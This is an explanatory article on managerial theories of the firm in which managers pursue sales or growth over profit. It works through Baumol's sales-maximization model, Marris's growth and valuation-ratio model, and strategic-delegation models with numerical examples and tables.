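# Managerial theories of firms that maximize growth instead of profit

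## What does it mean for a firm to maximize growth instead of profit?

Managerial theories of the firm are economic theories, most from the late 1950s and the 1960s, about large companies whose managers do not own them. Standard economic theory assumes that a firm seeks the greatest profit for its owners. William Baumol, Robin Marris, John Kenneth Galbraith and a few other economists doubted that this was true of big corporations. They argued that salaried managers have their own reasons to want a larger company, and will expand it further or faster than suits the owners if nobody stops them.

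The managers of a growth-maximizing firm expand it as fast as its constraints allow, even when this lowers its value to its owners. Managers who maximize value instead seek the highest present value of the firm's future payments to its owners. They may still grow the firm quickly and report losses for years, so the contrast is between growth and value, and a single year's profit is a poor guide to either.

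### Profit, reinvestment and value

Profit is what remains of a firm's revenue after its costs. The firm can pay it to the owners (in a company, the shareholders) as a dividend, or keep it as retained earnings and invest it in new plant, inventory or acquisitions. The retention ratio is the share of profit that the firm keeps. Return on capital is a year's profit divided by the capital invested in the business.

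Suppose that a firm neither borrows nor sells new shares, so that retained profit is its only source of new capital. Its capital then grows each year by the profit it keeps, and dividing that sum by the existing capital gives

growth rate = retention ratio × return on capital.

A firm with capital of 1,000 and a return of 12 per cent earns 120. If it keeps half, it adds 60 to its capital and grows by 6 per cent. It could grow by 12 per cent if it kept all its earnings. To grow faster than that, it must earn a higher return on its capital or raise money from lenders and investors.

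Whether the owners gain from the growth is a separate question that depends on present value. The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into that payment if the owners invested it today at the return they could get elsewhere for a similar risk. At a 10 per cent return, 110 due in a year has a present value of 100. A firm's value to its owners is the present value of everything it will pay them. Park (2022), in *From Managers to Markets*, describes this value more loosely as the present value of the company's earnings. Dividends are the safer measure, because adding retained profits to the later dividends they finance counts the same money twice.

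If dividends grow forever at a constant rate below 10 per cent, their present value is next year's dividend divided by the difference between 10 per cent and the growth rate. Here are three policies for the firm with capital of 1,000.

| Retention ratio | Return on capital | Growth rate | Next dividend | Value to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 6% | 60 | 1,500 |
| 75% | 12% | 9% | 30 | 3,000 |
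| 75% | 10% | 7.5% | 25 | 1,000 |

Growth at 9 per cent makes the owners richer than growth at 6 per cent, because the firm earns 12 per cent on money that would earn them 10 per cent elsewhere. The figure of 3,000 depends heavily on the assumption that this continues for ever. The bottom row shows the case that the managerial economists had in mind, in which managers have cut prices and taken on less profitable projects to keep the firm expanding, and the return has fallen to 10 per cent. The firm still grows faster than the cautious one in the top row, at 7.5 per cent against 6, but it is worth a third less.

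### Three reasons to grow

People who say a company puts growth before profit may mean any of three policies. The managers may want size for its own sake and accept projects that earn less than the owners could get elsewhere. They may be investing, giving up profit now through low prices or new capacity because they expect later profits to be worth more. Or they may be expanding to make rivals shrink, leave or never enter, so that the surviving firm can charge more. Only the first policy contradicts value maximization, since managers who maximize value will also invest, or start a price war, if they expect to recover more than the cost.

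Writers of the period moved between these meanings. Park cites accounts of car makers that held prices down after the Second World War to win market share, and a 1951 text that defined winning in business as making as much money as possible over the long run. Carl Kaysen, an economist close to the managerial school, acknowledged in 1957 that the large corporation's tendency to pursue growth might be a way of keeping its market power, in which case growth may not hurt the owners.

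The three are hard to tell apart in a firm's accounts. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, sorted company spending by its purpose. His classes include spending on extra output that costs more to make than it brings in, which lowers profit, and spending that current output does not require but that raises the firm's capacity or efficiency later. Both can depress this year's profit, and managers might cut prices at a loss either to earn more later or because they want a bigger company. The difference is what they expected to earn when they made the decision, which outsiders cannot observe. Later results help only somewhat, since a sound investment can fail and managers who merely wanted a bigger company can be lucky. Fast growth or current losses alone are therefore not enough to tell which policy a firm is following.

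### Owners without control

An owner who runs his own firm can choose to expand it unprofitably, but he pays for it with his own money. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means wrote that individuals or small groups had owned and managed the typical nineteenth-century firm, and that their personal wealth had limited its size. They argued that this kind of firm was giving way to corporations that combined the property of tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. The shareholders of such a corporation are too numerous, and their individual stakes too small, for them to direct the managers. Economists call this the separation of ownership and control.

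Means (1931) had already published the study behind the claim, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. He defined ownership as having interests in an enterprise and control as having the major powers over it, as when a child owns a business that a guardian controls. In a corporation, control is essentially the power to choose the board of directors. A small shareholder can ignore the election, attend a meeting where his vote counts for almost nothing, or sign a proxy that gives his vote to a committee. The existing management picks that committee, and so in effect picks its own successors. At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad held 0.34 per cent of the stock, the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent, and no director held even 0.1 per cent.

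Means classified 44 per cent of the 200 largest American non-financial corporations, with 58 per cent of the group's combined wealth, as management-controlled. He usually assumed that a shareholder with a holding below roughly 20 per cent could not dominate a company alone. That threshold is debatable. In a 1929 contest that Means describes, a Rockefeller holding of 14.5 per cent was enough to unseat the company's head, Colonel Stewart, though Means wondered whether a man of less prestige could have done it. Later studies used different cut-offs to identify manager-controlled firms, those in which no owner has a block of votes large enough to direct management.

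The evidence behind the 44 per cent was also thin. Cheffins (2019) points out in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* that Berle and Means had direct evidence for only 21 of the 88 companies they called management-controlled. For the rest, they presumed management control or traced control to another corporation they had classed as management-controlled. In 1940 a federal inquiry, the Temporary National Economic Committee, used its statutory powers to obtain the holdings of each company's twenty largest shareholders. It found a centre of ownership control in all but 61 of the top 200 companies, with families controlling 77, other corporations 56, and the two jointly 6. The committee recognized owner control more readily than Berle and Means did, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but they leave little doubt that the 1932 book claimed more than its evidence supported.

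The separation of ownership and control fits the companies that Baumol and Marris wrote about better than those that Berle and Means had counted. By 1950, according to a study that Cheffins cites, at least three-quarters of the chief executives and board chairmen of large companies owned less than one per cent of the voting stock. Scholars disagree about whether it fits today's companies. Institutions such as pension funds and asset managers now hold most shares in American public companies, and the legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon argued in 2013 that the premise of scattered ownership was no longer correct. Cheffins thinks the term still applies, because most institutions, especially index funds, stay passive.

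### What managers gain from size

Weak owners leave managers with latitude, but this alone does not show that managers will use it to pursue growth. *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)* (Chirat, 2020) gives Baumol's reasons why they would. Increasing a company's size raises managers' pay and expands their responsibilities more directly than increasing its profitability does. Falling sales also weaken a company's hold on its market and alienate customers, retailers and suppliers of capital. Galbraith added that growth improves the chances of promotion. In a company of constant size, subordinates mostly have to wait for someone above them to leave, whereas a growing company keeps creating posts, so the people who prepare its decisions share the chief executive's interest in expansion.

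Managers' desire for security can either encourage or limit growth. According to Park, Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human calculation would explain why some managers enlarge a firm to reduce the risk that it fails. But managers can also lose their jobs if the firm over-extends itself, and Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *Marris’s Model of the Managerial Enterprise*, attributes the financial limit on growth in that model to managers' desire for job security.

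These motives can affect the retention ratio. Kaysen inferred in 1965 that growth-seeking managers would retain more profit and pay lower dividends than profit-maximizing ones. Retained profit also appeals to managers because nobody outside the firm has to approve its use. According to figures Park reports, American corporations drew 64 per cent of their funds from internal sources between 1946 and 1953 and 73 per cent between 1954 and 1963. These figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, because a value-maximizing firm with good projects would also retain profit. The economist John Lintner denied at the time that companies had come to rely more on internal funds or had escaped the discipline of investors.

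Machlup doubted that ownership was the main issue. He noted that one could just as well argue that rich owners allow themselves aims other than profit, while professional managers pursue profit more single-mindedly because they are dedicated or better trained. He thought managers have discretion when they have no urgent worry about earnings. Where competition is effective, anything less than the highest obtainable profit falls below the normal return, so managers who want to keep their incomes must maximize profit. They have discretion only if newcomers are unlikely to enter and no existing rival is expanding so fast that it must take business from the others. This condition is awkward for a theory of growth, because several growth-maximizing firms in a slowly growing market would take each other's customers and use up the comfortable profits that allowed them to pursue growth. Machlup still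 accepted that a great many firms do not face vigorous competition, and that models of managerial discretion could apply to them.

### How the theories arose

In 1957, Galbraith published an article on why monetary policy works poorly against inflation in industries with few sellers. He argued that large companies in these industries hold prices steady to avoid uncertainty, and so earn less profit than they could. Baumol sent him a manuscript in response on 6 January 1958. He agreed that such companies do not maximize profit, but objected that a preference for steady prices cannot explain how high those prices are. He proposed instead that managers maximize sales revenue. Galbraith replied within days that Baumol contradicted himself by assuming that firms care about sales when they set prices but about profit when they invest. On 17 January, Baumol conceded that firms could not put both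 sales and profit first, and suggested that they maximize sales while earning at least an acceptable minimum profit.

That formula, known as sales maximization, became the core of an August 1958 article by Baumol and of his book *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959). Chirat reconstructed the exchange from Galbraith's archive and concludes that it largely explains the form of Baumol's model. The dates support this conclusion, as does Baumol's remark that he wrote the chapters on sales maximization about two months before the book went to the publisher. However, the idea of maximizing sales was already in the manuscript Baumol sent, so Galbraith's letters could have influenced how he combined it with profit, but not the idea itself.

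Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* also appeared in 1959, and readers often group it with the managerial theories, although Penrose was asking a different question. She wanted to know what limits how fast a firm can expand, and concluded that it was the time existing managers need to plan for growth and absorb new colleagues. In her account, firms want profit in order to reinvest it, so in the long run seeking profit and seeking growth lead to the same investments. She thought managers need to pay only enough in dividends to keep the shares attractive. Profit therefore stays largely inside the firm, and whether this benefits the owners depends on the return it earns there.

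In 1962, Baumol shifted his focus from the level of sales to their rate of growth. In *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise* (1963) and a 1964 book, Marris took growth of the company's capital as the managers' goal, which gave retained profit a larger role. He also added the threat of takeover as a limit on managers. Marris thanked Baumol, though his colleague Adrian Wood recalls that Marris worked out the theory largely on his own. The three main authors thus differ over what managers want and what limits them.

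Galbraith drew on Baumol and Marris in *The New Industrial State* (1967), where he called the managers and specialists who run a large corporation the "technostructure". Its members prize their autonomy. Losses threaten that autonomy because they invite outsiders to interfere, while profit beyond a certain level goes to shareholders and adds little to it. So the technostructure first secures a safe minimum of earnings and then seeks the fastest possible growth of sales. In 1973 Galbraith wrote to the economist Paul Sweezy that he had not really meant to oppose growth to profit, although he still put growth first because it made the rest of his account of the economy fit together.

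By then the managerial school was losing influence. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) recast the separation of ownership and control as a problem of agency costs, the losses that arise when one person acts on another's behalf. In their theory, managers may waste the owners' money in many ways, and needless expansion is only one of them. Many legal scholars credit such ideas with the shift toward shareholders' interests in the following decades. Park gives more weight to investors starting to price shares on earnings forecasts, which meant that a company's share price fell when its managers missed the forecasts.

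## What happens when managers maximize sales subject to a minimum profit?

Baumol's managers maximize sales subject to a minimum profit. Chirat notes that sales here means revenue, not units sold. The distinction matters because a firm that keeps cutting its price will eventually sell more units for less revenue. Baumol took the minimum profit as given. It is roughly what managers must earn to keep shareholders and lenders willing to supply capital.

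### The static model

Consider a company that can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make. Overhead, the cost that stays the same whatever the output, is 500. Revenue is then Q(100 − Q), and

profit = Q(100 − Q) − 20Q − 500 = 80Q − Q² − 500.

Profit is highest, at 1,100, when the firm sells 40 units at 60 each. A forty-first unit would add 19 to revenue and 20 to costs, so a profit maximizer stops at 40. Revenue keeps rising until output reaches 50, but profit at that point is only 1,000, so managers who need at least 1,075 cannot produce that much. Outputs of 35 and 45 both give a profit of exactly 1,075, and a sales maximizer picks 45, at a price of 55, because it brings in more revenue. Compared with the profit maximizer, these managers give up 25 of profit to gain 75 of revenue.

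Now suppose that overhead rises by 16, perhaps because the company's rent goes up.

| Firm | Overhead | Output | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximizer | 500 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,100 |
| Profit maximizer | 516 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,084 |
| Sales maximizer | 500 | 45 | 55 | 2,475 | 1,075 |
| Sales maximizer | 516 | 43 | 57 | 2,451 | 1,075 |

The profit maximizer keeps its price and output the same, because the higher rent doesn't affect whether one more unit is worth selling. Its owners absorb the loss. The sales maximizer would fall below the minimum profit if it did the same, so it cuts output to 43 and raises its price to 57. This increases its profit because it had been charging less than the most profitable price. Baumol, as quoted by Chirat, says such a firm has a "reserve of unclaimed profits". The reserve here is 25, so if overhead rose by that much,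 the sales maximizer would use it all and charge 60, like the profit maximizer.

This prediction is valuable because most other changes push both kinds of firm in the same direction. If the unit cost rises from 20 to 20.50, the profit maximizer raises its price from 60 to 60.25 and the sales maximizer from 55 to 58. An economist who sees a company raise its prices after a wage increase therefore learns little about what its managers want. Only a change in overhead, or in a similar fixed charge such as an annual tax of a set amount, changes the sales maximizer's price but not the profit maximizer's.

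Even so, a price rise after an increase in overhead would only be evidence against profit maximization, not proof that managers maximize sales. Galbraith's companies prefer steady prices, so they have "unliquidated monopoly gains" when demand grows, and they collect them later, when a wage increase gives them the occasion. Such a company might well raise prices after an increase in overhead too. Galbraith and Baumol did differ about what happens when demand is strong. Galbraith expected companies to let unfilled orders pile up, while Baumol thought a sales maximizer would make everything it could sell without cutting its price, unless its capacity had fallen behind or its managers were too worried about the future to invest.

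### Advertising and the profit constraint

The overhead prediction depends on the minimum profit being high enough to restrain the managers. If the minimum is only 900, they sell 50 units, where revenue peaks, and earn a profit of 1,000. An extra 16 of overhead reduces profit to 984, still above the minimum, so they have no reason to change their price.

Baumol closed this gap by assuming that more advertising always raises revenue, whereas cutting the price further would lower it. Managers whose profit was 100 above the minimum would therefore spend the excess on advertising even if it brought in only 10 of extra revenue, and would continue until profit fell to the minimum. Haveman and De Bartolo (1968), in *The Revenue Maximization Oligopoly Model*, describe this as a demonstration that no combination of output and advertising can give both the highest revenue and a profit above the minimum.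 The conclusion follows from Baumol's assumption, but if buyers stop responding once they have seen enough advertisements, more advertising would not raise revenue, and profit can stay above the minimum.

The economists who took up the point in the 1960s mostly did not question that assumption and instead debated what the firm would look like after it had spent its surplus. In R. L. Sandmeyer's 1964 account, a company starts at its revenue peak with surplus profit, spends the surplus on advertising, which raises the revenue it can earn, and repeats this until the surplus is gone. But he treated production costs as fixed, so extra units cost nothing to make. Haveman and De Bartolo objected that this was only a special case of Baumol's model. When each unit costs something, managers do better to cut production and move the money into advertising, until the last dollar spent on either brings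 in the same revenue. The resulting firm produces less than Sandmeyer's, advertises more, charges a higher price and earns more revenue.

This makes the overhead test harder to use. In Sandmeyer's version, managers would cover a rent increase entirely by cutting advertising. In the more general version, they would cut both advertising and production, and because less advertising weakens demand, the price might not rise. A researcher would have to track both output and advertising instead of relying on the price.

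### The 1962 version

Curwen (1976), in *Growth Models*, attributes Baumol's growth model to his dissatisfaction with the static one. In the static model, managers earn the minimum profit because they have to, whereas in the growth model they want profit because it pays for expansion, directly when they retain it and indirectly when it attracts more funds from investors. Baumol called profit an instrumental variable, one that managers choose in order to achieve growth.

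Managers cannot expand a firm without limit because expansion has its own costs, which rise with its speed. *Profit, Growth and Sales Maximization (1972)* traces this idea to Penrose and credits Baumol's 1962 paper with the most elegant formulation of it. Suppose, in a simple example that is not Baumol's, that a firm would earn 15 per cent on its capital if it did not grow, and that each percentage point of growth lowers this return by half a point. The firm has no outside finance, and its sales grow at the same rate as its capital. At 6 per cent growth it earns 12 per cent, twice what it needs to fund the expansion. At 10 per cent growth it earns 10 per cent and must retain all of it, leaving nothing for dividends. At 12 per cent growth it would earn only 9 per cent, too little to fund the expansion. The fastest growth it can sustain is therefore 10 per cent.

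This version removes an awkward feature of the static model, which took the minimum profit as given. It also makes the firm more conventional, because managers who need profit for next year's expansion have a reason to protect their margins this year and may set much the same price as a profit maximizer. Higher overhead would still slow the firm's growth. If it took another 1.5 per cent of capital each year, the fastest sustainable growth in the example would fall from 10 to 9 per cent. But a value-maximizing firm that could not borrow might also have to slow down, so the response to higher overhead no longer clearly distinguishes the hypotheses.

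### The early tests

Economists began to test sales maximization against company accounts in the 1960s. Mielcarek (2017), in *Contemporary Theory of Firm Growth*, describes two of these studies, both published in 1967. In one, Mabry and Siders found positive and significant correlations between sales and profits for 120 large American corporations from 1952 to 1963. In 25 of the firms, sales exceeded the level that would have maximized profit, as Baumol's theory requires, but sales and profits still rose and fell together in most of those firms. Mabry and Siders concluded that the sales maximization and profit maximization hypotheses were compatible.

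Mielcarek counts this as evidence against Baumol, arguing that a sales maximizer trades profit for sales and the two should therefore move in opposite directions. The inference does not hold over twelve years, because one would expect a positive correlation from almost any sensible firm in a growing economy. Sales and profit move in opposite directions only if managers sell more while demand and costs stay the same. Suppose that demand grows, so that the company in the example can now charge 104 − Q. With no advertising, the sales maximizer would sell 52 units at 52. Its revenue would rise from 2,475 to 2,704, and its profit from 1,075 to 1,164. A profit maximizer's revenue and profit would rise as well. If the sales maximizer spent the extra profit on advertising, its profit would stay at 1,075 while its sales grew, and the correlation would be zero.

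Marshall Hall's test followed the theory more closely. He used data for 1960 to 1962 on 99 corporations in 14 industries, taken from *Fortune*'s annual list, to test whether companies that earned more than the minimum profit went on to increase their sales. His regressions showed no significant relationship, and he wrote that the findings lent "no support" to the hypothesis.

This result is more damaging but still not decisive. Company accounts do not show the profit that managers regard as the minimum, so any such test has to estimate it, and a poor estimate would hide a real effect. Three years is also a short time for managers to respond, especially if they have to build capacity first. If Baumol was right about advertising, managers spend surplus profit as it appears, which leaves little for a researcher to find. A positive result would have been ambiguous too, because profitable companies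 have good reasons to expand even when their managers care only about value.

Mielcarek gives another reason why managers preoccupied with sales may still care about profit. Suppose a company has fixed overhead of 400 and keeps half of every dollar of sales after its other costs. At sales of 1,000 it earns 100, and it can raise profit by 10 per cent by increasing sales by 2 per cent. At sales of 1,200 it earns 200, and raising profit by another 10 per cent requires a 3.3 per cent increase in sales. Managers who have promised investors steady profit growth will therefore have to raise sales by a larger percentage each year. Mielcarek regards the choice between the two hypotheses as an open question, both in theory and in the data.

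Some researchers tested the theory less directly, by asking whether executives' pay follows sales more closely than profit. Even if it does, that would not explain why the owners agreed to pay them that way.

### Why owners might want managers to chase sales

In Baumol's model, managers pursue sales at the owners' expense. In the 1980s, several economists showed that owners who care only about profit might want managers to do this. The argument assumes a market with a few large sellers that watch one another, and the static model above leaves out such rivals.

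Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, begins with a company that has a market to itself and a newcomer considering entry. The newcomer will make money only if the company does not fight. Once the newcomer has entered, fighting is less profitable for the company than sharing the market, so managers who care about profit cannot credibly threaten to fight. If the owners have handed control to someone known to dislike losing sales, the threat becomes credible and the newcomer stays out. The company then earns more than it would have under a manager who maximized profit. Vickers took the general idea from Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that a government can make its threats credible by giving command to an officer whose motives are well known.

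Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what the managers' contracts would look like, and Steven Sklivas published a similar analysis in the same year. Their model has two stages. The owner of each firm first decides how to reward the manager. The managers then learn each other's contracts and choose how much to produce, and the market sets the price at which the whole output sells. Economists call this second stage Cournot competition. Each manager tries to maximize

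w × profit + (1 − w) × sales,

where the owner chooses w. Profit is sales minus cost, so this is the same as sales minus w times cost. A manager whose contract puts a weight of 0.25 on profit therefore behaves as if a unit that costs 20 cost only 5.

Suppose two firms share a market in which the price is 80 minus their combined output, and each has a unit cost of 20 and no overhead. If both managers maximize profit, each firm sells 20 units and earns 400. If one owner instead writes a contract with w = 0.25 while the rival still maximizes profit, the manager with the sales incentive produces 30 units. The rival expects this and cuts its output from 20 units to 15, because selling more would lower the price too much. The price falls from 40 to 35, but the firm with the sales incentive sells enough extra units to raise its profit to 450, while the rival's profit falls to 225.

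The owner could not get this result by announcing an output of 30. With the rival selling 15, a profit-maximizing firm would prefer to sell 22.5, and the rival knows it. The contract works because it gives the manager a personal reason to carry out the plan.

| Owners' choice | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reward profit only | 20 and 20 | 40 | 400 and 400 |
| One rewards sales, the other profit | 30 and 15 | 35 | 450 and 225 |
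| Both reward sales | 24 and 24 | 32 | 288 and 288 |

The other owner can do the same. When each owner picks the best contract given the other's, both choose w = 0.4, both firms sell 24 units, and each earns 288. Both would earn more if both rewarded profit, but neither can gain by switching back alone, because an owner who did so against a rival with w = 0.4 would earn only 256. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Consumers benefit from the lower price.

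A company in this market would look much like one of Baumol's, because its manager would have a bonus tied to sales and would sell more than the profit-maximizing amount. But the owners would have set up the bonus themselves, so an outsider could not treat it as a sign that they had lost control.

Much depends on rivals knowing the contract and believing it will last. An owner who could secretly revise the contract would want to, because a smaller output is more profitable once the rival is holding back. Fershtman and Judd reply that firms seldom change managers' contracts, that managers who compete repeatedly learn each other's incentives, and that owners want their contracts known. They also find that owners depart less from rewarding profit alone when they are uncertain about costs as they write the contract, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation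 game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let managers bargain over their contracts instead of accepting what owners offer, and find that sales incentives and the resulting dilemma can disappear.

### When firms compete on price

The advice to owners reverses when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. Greater output by one firm makes its rival want to produce less, but a higher price at one firm lets its rival charge more too. Fershtman and Judd show that owners then want managers to keep prices up, so they penalize managers for sales.

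Suppose there are two firms, and the number of units each sells is 84 minus twice its own profit margin per unit plus its rival's margin. If both maximize profit, each takes a margin of 28 and earns 1,568. If one owner induces a manager to take a margin of 30 instead, the rival raises its own margin to 28.5. The first firm then earns 1,575, and the rival earns about 1,625. When both owners write the best such contracts, each firm earns about 1,633. Both owners are therefore better off than under profit maximization, but customers pay more.

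The strategic argument for sales incentives fits industries where companies commit to production or capacity and then sell their output at whatever price they can get. It fails for companies that mainly match each other's list prices. Baumol's own explanation, that managers like size, does not depend on how companies compete.

Clarke (1984), in *A Note on Revenue‐Maximising Oligopoly*, finds that an increase in the number of firms raises the price when firms maximize sales, whereas it lowers the price when they maximize profit. A simple explanation is that each firm must still earn the same minimum profit from a smaller share of the market, so it needs a larger margin on each unit.

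### Differences in cost

Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits*, doubts that an organization can pursue a precise blend of sales and profit. In his model, managers choose either sales or profit as their goal and then compete on quantity, as in Fershtman and Judd's model. They do not have to earn a minimum profit, but they judge each goal by the profit it brings, so they pursue sales for a different reason than Baumol's managers do.

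When two firms have equal costs and both produce something, a sales maximizer always earns more profit than a profit-maximizing rival, because it sells more at the same price and unit cost. Depending on its costs, though, the firm might have earned even more by maximizing profit itself. A manager who pursues only sales ignores costs and so overproduces, which does more harm when each unit costs more to make.

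Brady illustrates this with a market where nobody will pay more than 25. If the price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold, his formulas give the profits below.

| Unit cost of both firms | Both choose profit | One chooses sales, the other profit | Both choose sales | What managers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1 each | 44.8 and 18.8 | 19.4 each | Both choose sales |
| 8 | 32.1 each | 33.0 and 9.0 | 2.8 each | One chooses each |
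| 9 | 28.4 each | 26.4 and 5.4 | −5.6 each | Both choose profit |

The boundaries lie at a quarter and a third of the highest price anyone would pay, here 6.25 and 8.33. Below a quarter, managers are in the prisoner's dilemma described above. Above a third, both maximize profit, as in the textbooks. Between the two, it pays to be the only sales maximizer, but if both maximize sales, they earn almost nothing. Brady adds that managers in this middle range may take the risk anyway if others judge them by their lead over their rival.

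These boundaries come partly from Brady's all-or-nothing choice. In Fershtman and Judd's model, an owner can add a small sales incentive where a large one would be ruinous, so owners with equal and known costs always reward sales to some extent. Brady's restriction is realistic if large organizations cannot follow finely balanced instructions. If they can, his finding that the dilemma occurs only when costs are low would be weaker.

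A difference in cost often decides which firm pursues sales. If one firm's unit cost stays at 9 and the other's falls to 8, the lower-cost firm gains by switching its goal to sales, earning 37.8 instead of the 36 it would earn if both maximized profit. The other firm still does best by maximizing profit, although its earnings fall from 25 to 5.4. Brady finds six types of outcome, depending on the two firms' costs. In three of them, only one combination of goals is stable and the firms choose different goals, and the lower-cost firm is always the one that pursues sales. If real companies behaved like this, a researcher who found that sales-seeking firms earned more than their rivals would have to check whether those firms already had lower costs before they pursued sales. Brady leaves to later research the question of whether low-cost firms actually tend to pursue sales.

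## How does Marris's model trade growth against the value of the firm?

Baumol's managers expand until profit falls to a required minimum or, in his 1962 version, until the firm runs out of money to invest. Marris added a stock market, in which managers who expand too fast lower the company's share price. If the price falls far enough, an outsider can profit by buying the company and replacing them. Managers therefore have to decide how much of the share price to give up for growth.

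### Growth of demand and growth of capital

To grow over decades, a firm needs more customers and more capacity to serve them. Marris analysed the growth of demand and the supply of finance separately before combining them. Sales of any one product eventually level off, so the firm must keep spending on research and marketing to launch new ones. *The Classic Marris Model*, a teaching summary, notes that a firm with few new products may at first raise both its growth and its return on capital by developing more. After that, returns diminish, and the return on capital, p, falls as the growth rate, g, rises. Fast expansion also strains the existing managers, an effect Penrose studied, and this lowers the return further.

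The firm pays for new capacity with retained profit, loans and new shares. If it can finance α of new investment for each 1 of profit, its capital grows at the rate αp, where p is the rate of profit on capital. Without outside finance, α is the retention ratio. A firm that keeps half its profit and borrows another 20 for every 100 it keeps has an α of 0.6. Managers can raise α by cutting dividends or borrowing more, but lenders limit how much they will lend to a firm of a given size, and managers fear that heavy debt could threaten their own positions.

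If demand outgrew capacity year after year, the firm could not fill its orders, and if capacity outgrew demand, plant would stand idle. Marris therefore required the two growth rates to be equal:

growth of demand = growth of capital = αp.

In an example with invented numbers, the return on capital is p = 0.12 − 5g², where g is the growth rate. A firm that stands still earns 12 per cent, and the return falls faster as growth rises. With α at 0.5, the two sides balance at a growth rate of 5.3 per cent and a return of 10.6 per cent. If managers raise α to 0.6, growth rises to 6.1 per cent and the return falls to 10.1 per cent (ignoring interest on any loans). Each value of α gives one growth rate, so managers who set the firm's financial policy also choose how fast it grows.

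### The valuation ratio

To find what this does to the owners, assume again that retained profit is the only source of finance. A firm with capital K earns pK and must keep gK to grow at the rate g, which leaves a dividend of (p − g)K. If owners require a return of i, the formula for steadily growing dividends values the firm at (p − g)K / (i − g). Its value per unit of capital is therefore

v = (p − g) / (i − g).

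Marris called v the valuation ratio, and the economist James Tobin later called it q. A firm with a v of 1.2 is worth 20 per cent more than the capital invested in it. The formula only works if g is below i, because otherwise the present values of later dividends never shrink and their sum is infinite. Wood (2025), in *A Theory of Profits fifty years on*, suggests that this condition should hold because faster growth is riskier, so owners would require a higher return.

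Faster growth lowers the next dividend, because the firm keeps more of its profit and p falls. This pushes v down, but later dividends also grow faster, which pushes it up.

Selling new shares would not change the formula. If the firm paid higher dividends and sold shares to replace the cash, its owners as a group would still receive (p − g)K after subtracting what they paid for the new shares. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller had argued in 1961 that dividend policy does not affect a company's value in ideal markets. According to Wood, Marris came to accept that financial ratios did not matter to the choice of growth rate, but Wood decided that Modigliani and Miller were almost entirely wrong about real companies. If Wood is right, some firms cannot raise enough money to grow even as fast as their owners would like.

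### Growth at 2.25 per cent and at 6 per cent

Suppose that owners require 10 per cent and the return on capital is again 0.12 − 5g².

| Growth rate | Return on capital | Retention ratio | Valuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.00% | 0% | 1.20 |
| 2.25% | 11.75% | 19% | 1.23 |
| 4% | 11.20% | 36% | 1.20 |
| 5% | 10.75% | 47% | 1.15 |
| 6% | 10.20% | 59% | 1.05 |
| 7% | 9.55% | 73% | 0.85 |

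The valuation ratio peaks at a growth rate of about 2.25 per cent, which is the rate a value-maximizing firm would choose. The ratio changes little near this peak, so managers can raise growth to 4 per cent and the owners lose only 2 per cent of the firm's value. The owners lose much more when growth rises from 5 to 6 per cent.

Suppose the takeover constraint is 1.05, meaning that an outsider would find the firm worth buying if v fell any lower. Growth-maximizing managers then choose a growth rate of 6 per cent. The firm still earns 10.2 per cent on its capital, more than its owners require, but it grows much faster than suits them. In this model, faster growth lowers the return on all the firm's capital, including the part it already had. An average return above the cost of capital therefore does not prove that managers are serving the owners.

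If both firms start with capital of 1,000, the value-maximizing firm has about 1,950 after 30 years and the growth-maximizing firm about 5,740, almost three times as much. By then the growth-maximizing firm also has a higher stock market value, about 6,030 compared with 2,390. Its dividend is lower for the first 23 years and higher after that.

### Who bears the loss

The growth-maximizing firm is larger after 30 years, but the value-maximizing firm served its shareholders better because it paid much larger dividends in the early years. If the owners of both firms had reinvested every dividend at 10 per cent, those of the value-maximizing firm would have about 21,400 after 30 years, and those of the growth-maximizing firm about 18,300.

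Whoever holds the shares when investors learn of the growth policy bears the loss. The firm's value drops at once by 14 per cent, from 1,225 to 1,050. People who buy later lose nothing, because they pay the lower price. They receive a dividend of 42 on shares worth 1,050, a yield of 4 per cent, and the shares gain 6 per cent a year, which gives them the 10 per cent they require. Buyers of shares in the value-maximizing firm also earn 10 per cent, with more of it in dividends. If investors had already expected the growth policy when the founders sold their shares, the founders would have borne the loss. Researchers therefore cannot identify growth-maximizing firms by looking for poor share returns in the years after they adopted the policy.

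### Growth and security

Marris's managers value security as well as growth, and the valuation ratio represents their security because a higher ratio makes the company less attractive to buy. *Takeovers and managerial choice* (1981), a chapter of Hiroyuki Odagiri's book *The Theory of Growth in a Corporate Economy*, models this in two ways. Managers may seek the fastest growth at which the firm survives outside interference, or they may weigh the probability of survival against the growth rate. In the example, managers who weighed the two might stop at 5 per cent and keep the valuation ratio at 1.15, giving up a percentage point of growth for more security. Marris had drawn such trade-offs too, and Wood reports that Marris considered this approach "obviously superior" but inconvenient to work with.

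The takeover constraint depends on who might bid. Cleasby (1982), in *Economic Theory and Merger Behaviour*, quotes Marris's explanation that a raider works out the most he would pay for the shares, given the policy he would follow after taking over. A raid is likely if the highest such valuation among possible raiders exceeds the market price. In the example, a raider who planned to cut growth to 2.25 per cent would value the growth-maximizing firm at 1,225, which is 175 more than its market price. But he has to pay advisers, offer shareholders a premium, and allow for the chance that he has misjudged the business. If these costs come to 175, the managers are just safe from a raid.

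Shleifer and Vishny argue in *Management entrenchment* that chief executives also make themselves harder to replace by spending shareholders' money on projects that suit their own talents and experience. Excessive growth in these areas then protects the managers' jobs, so they do not have to choose between growth and security.

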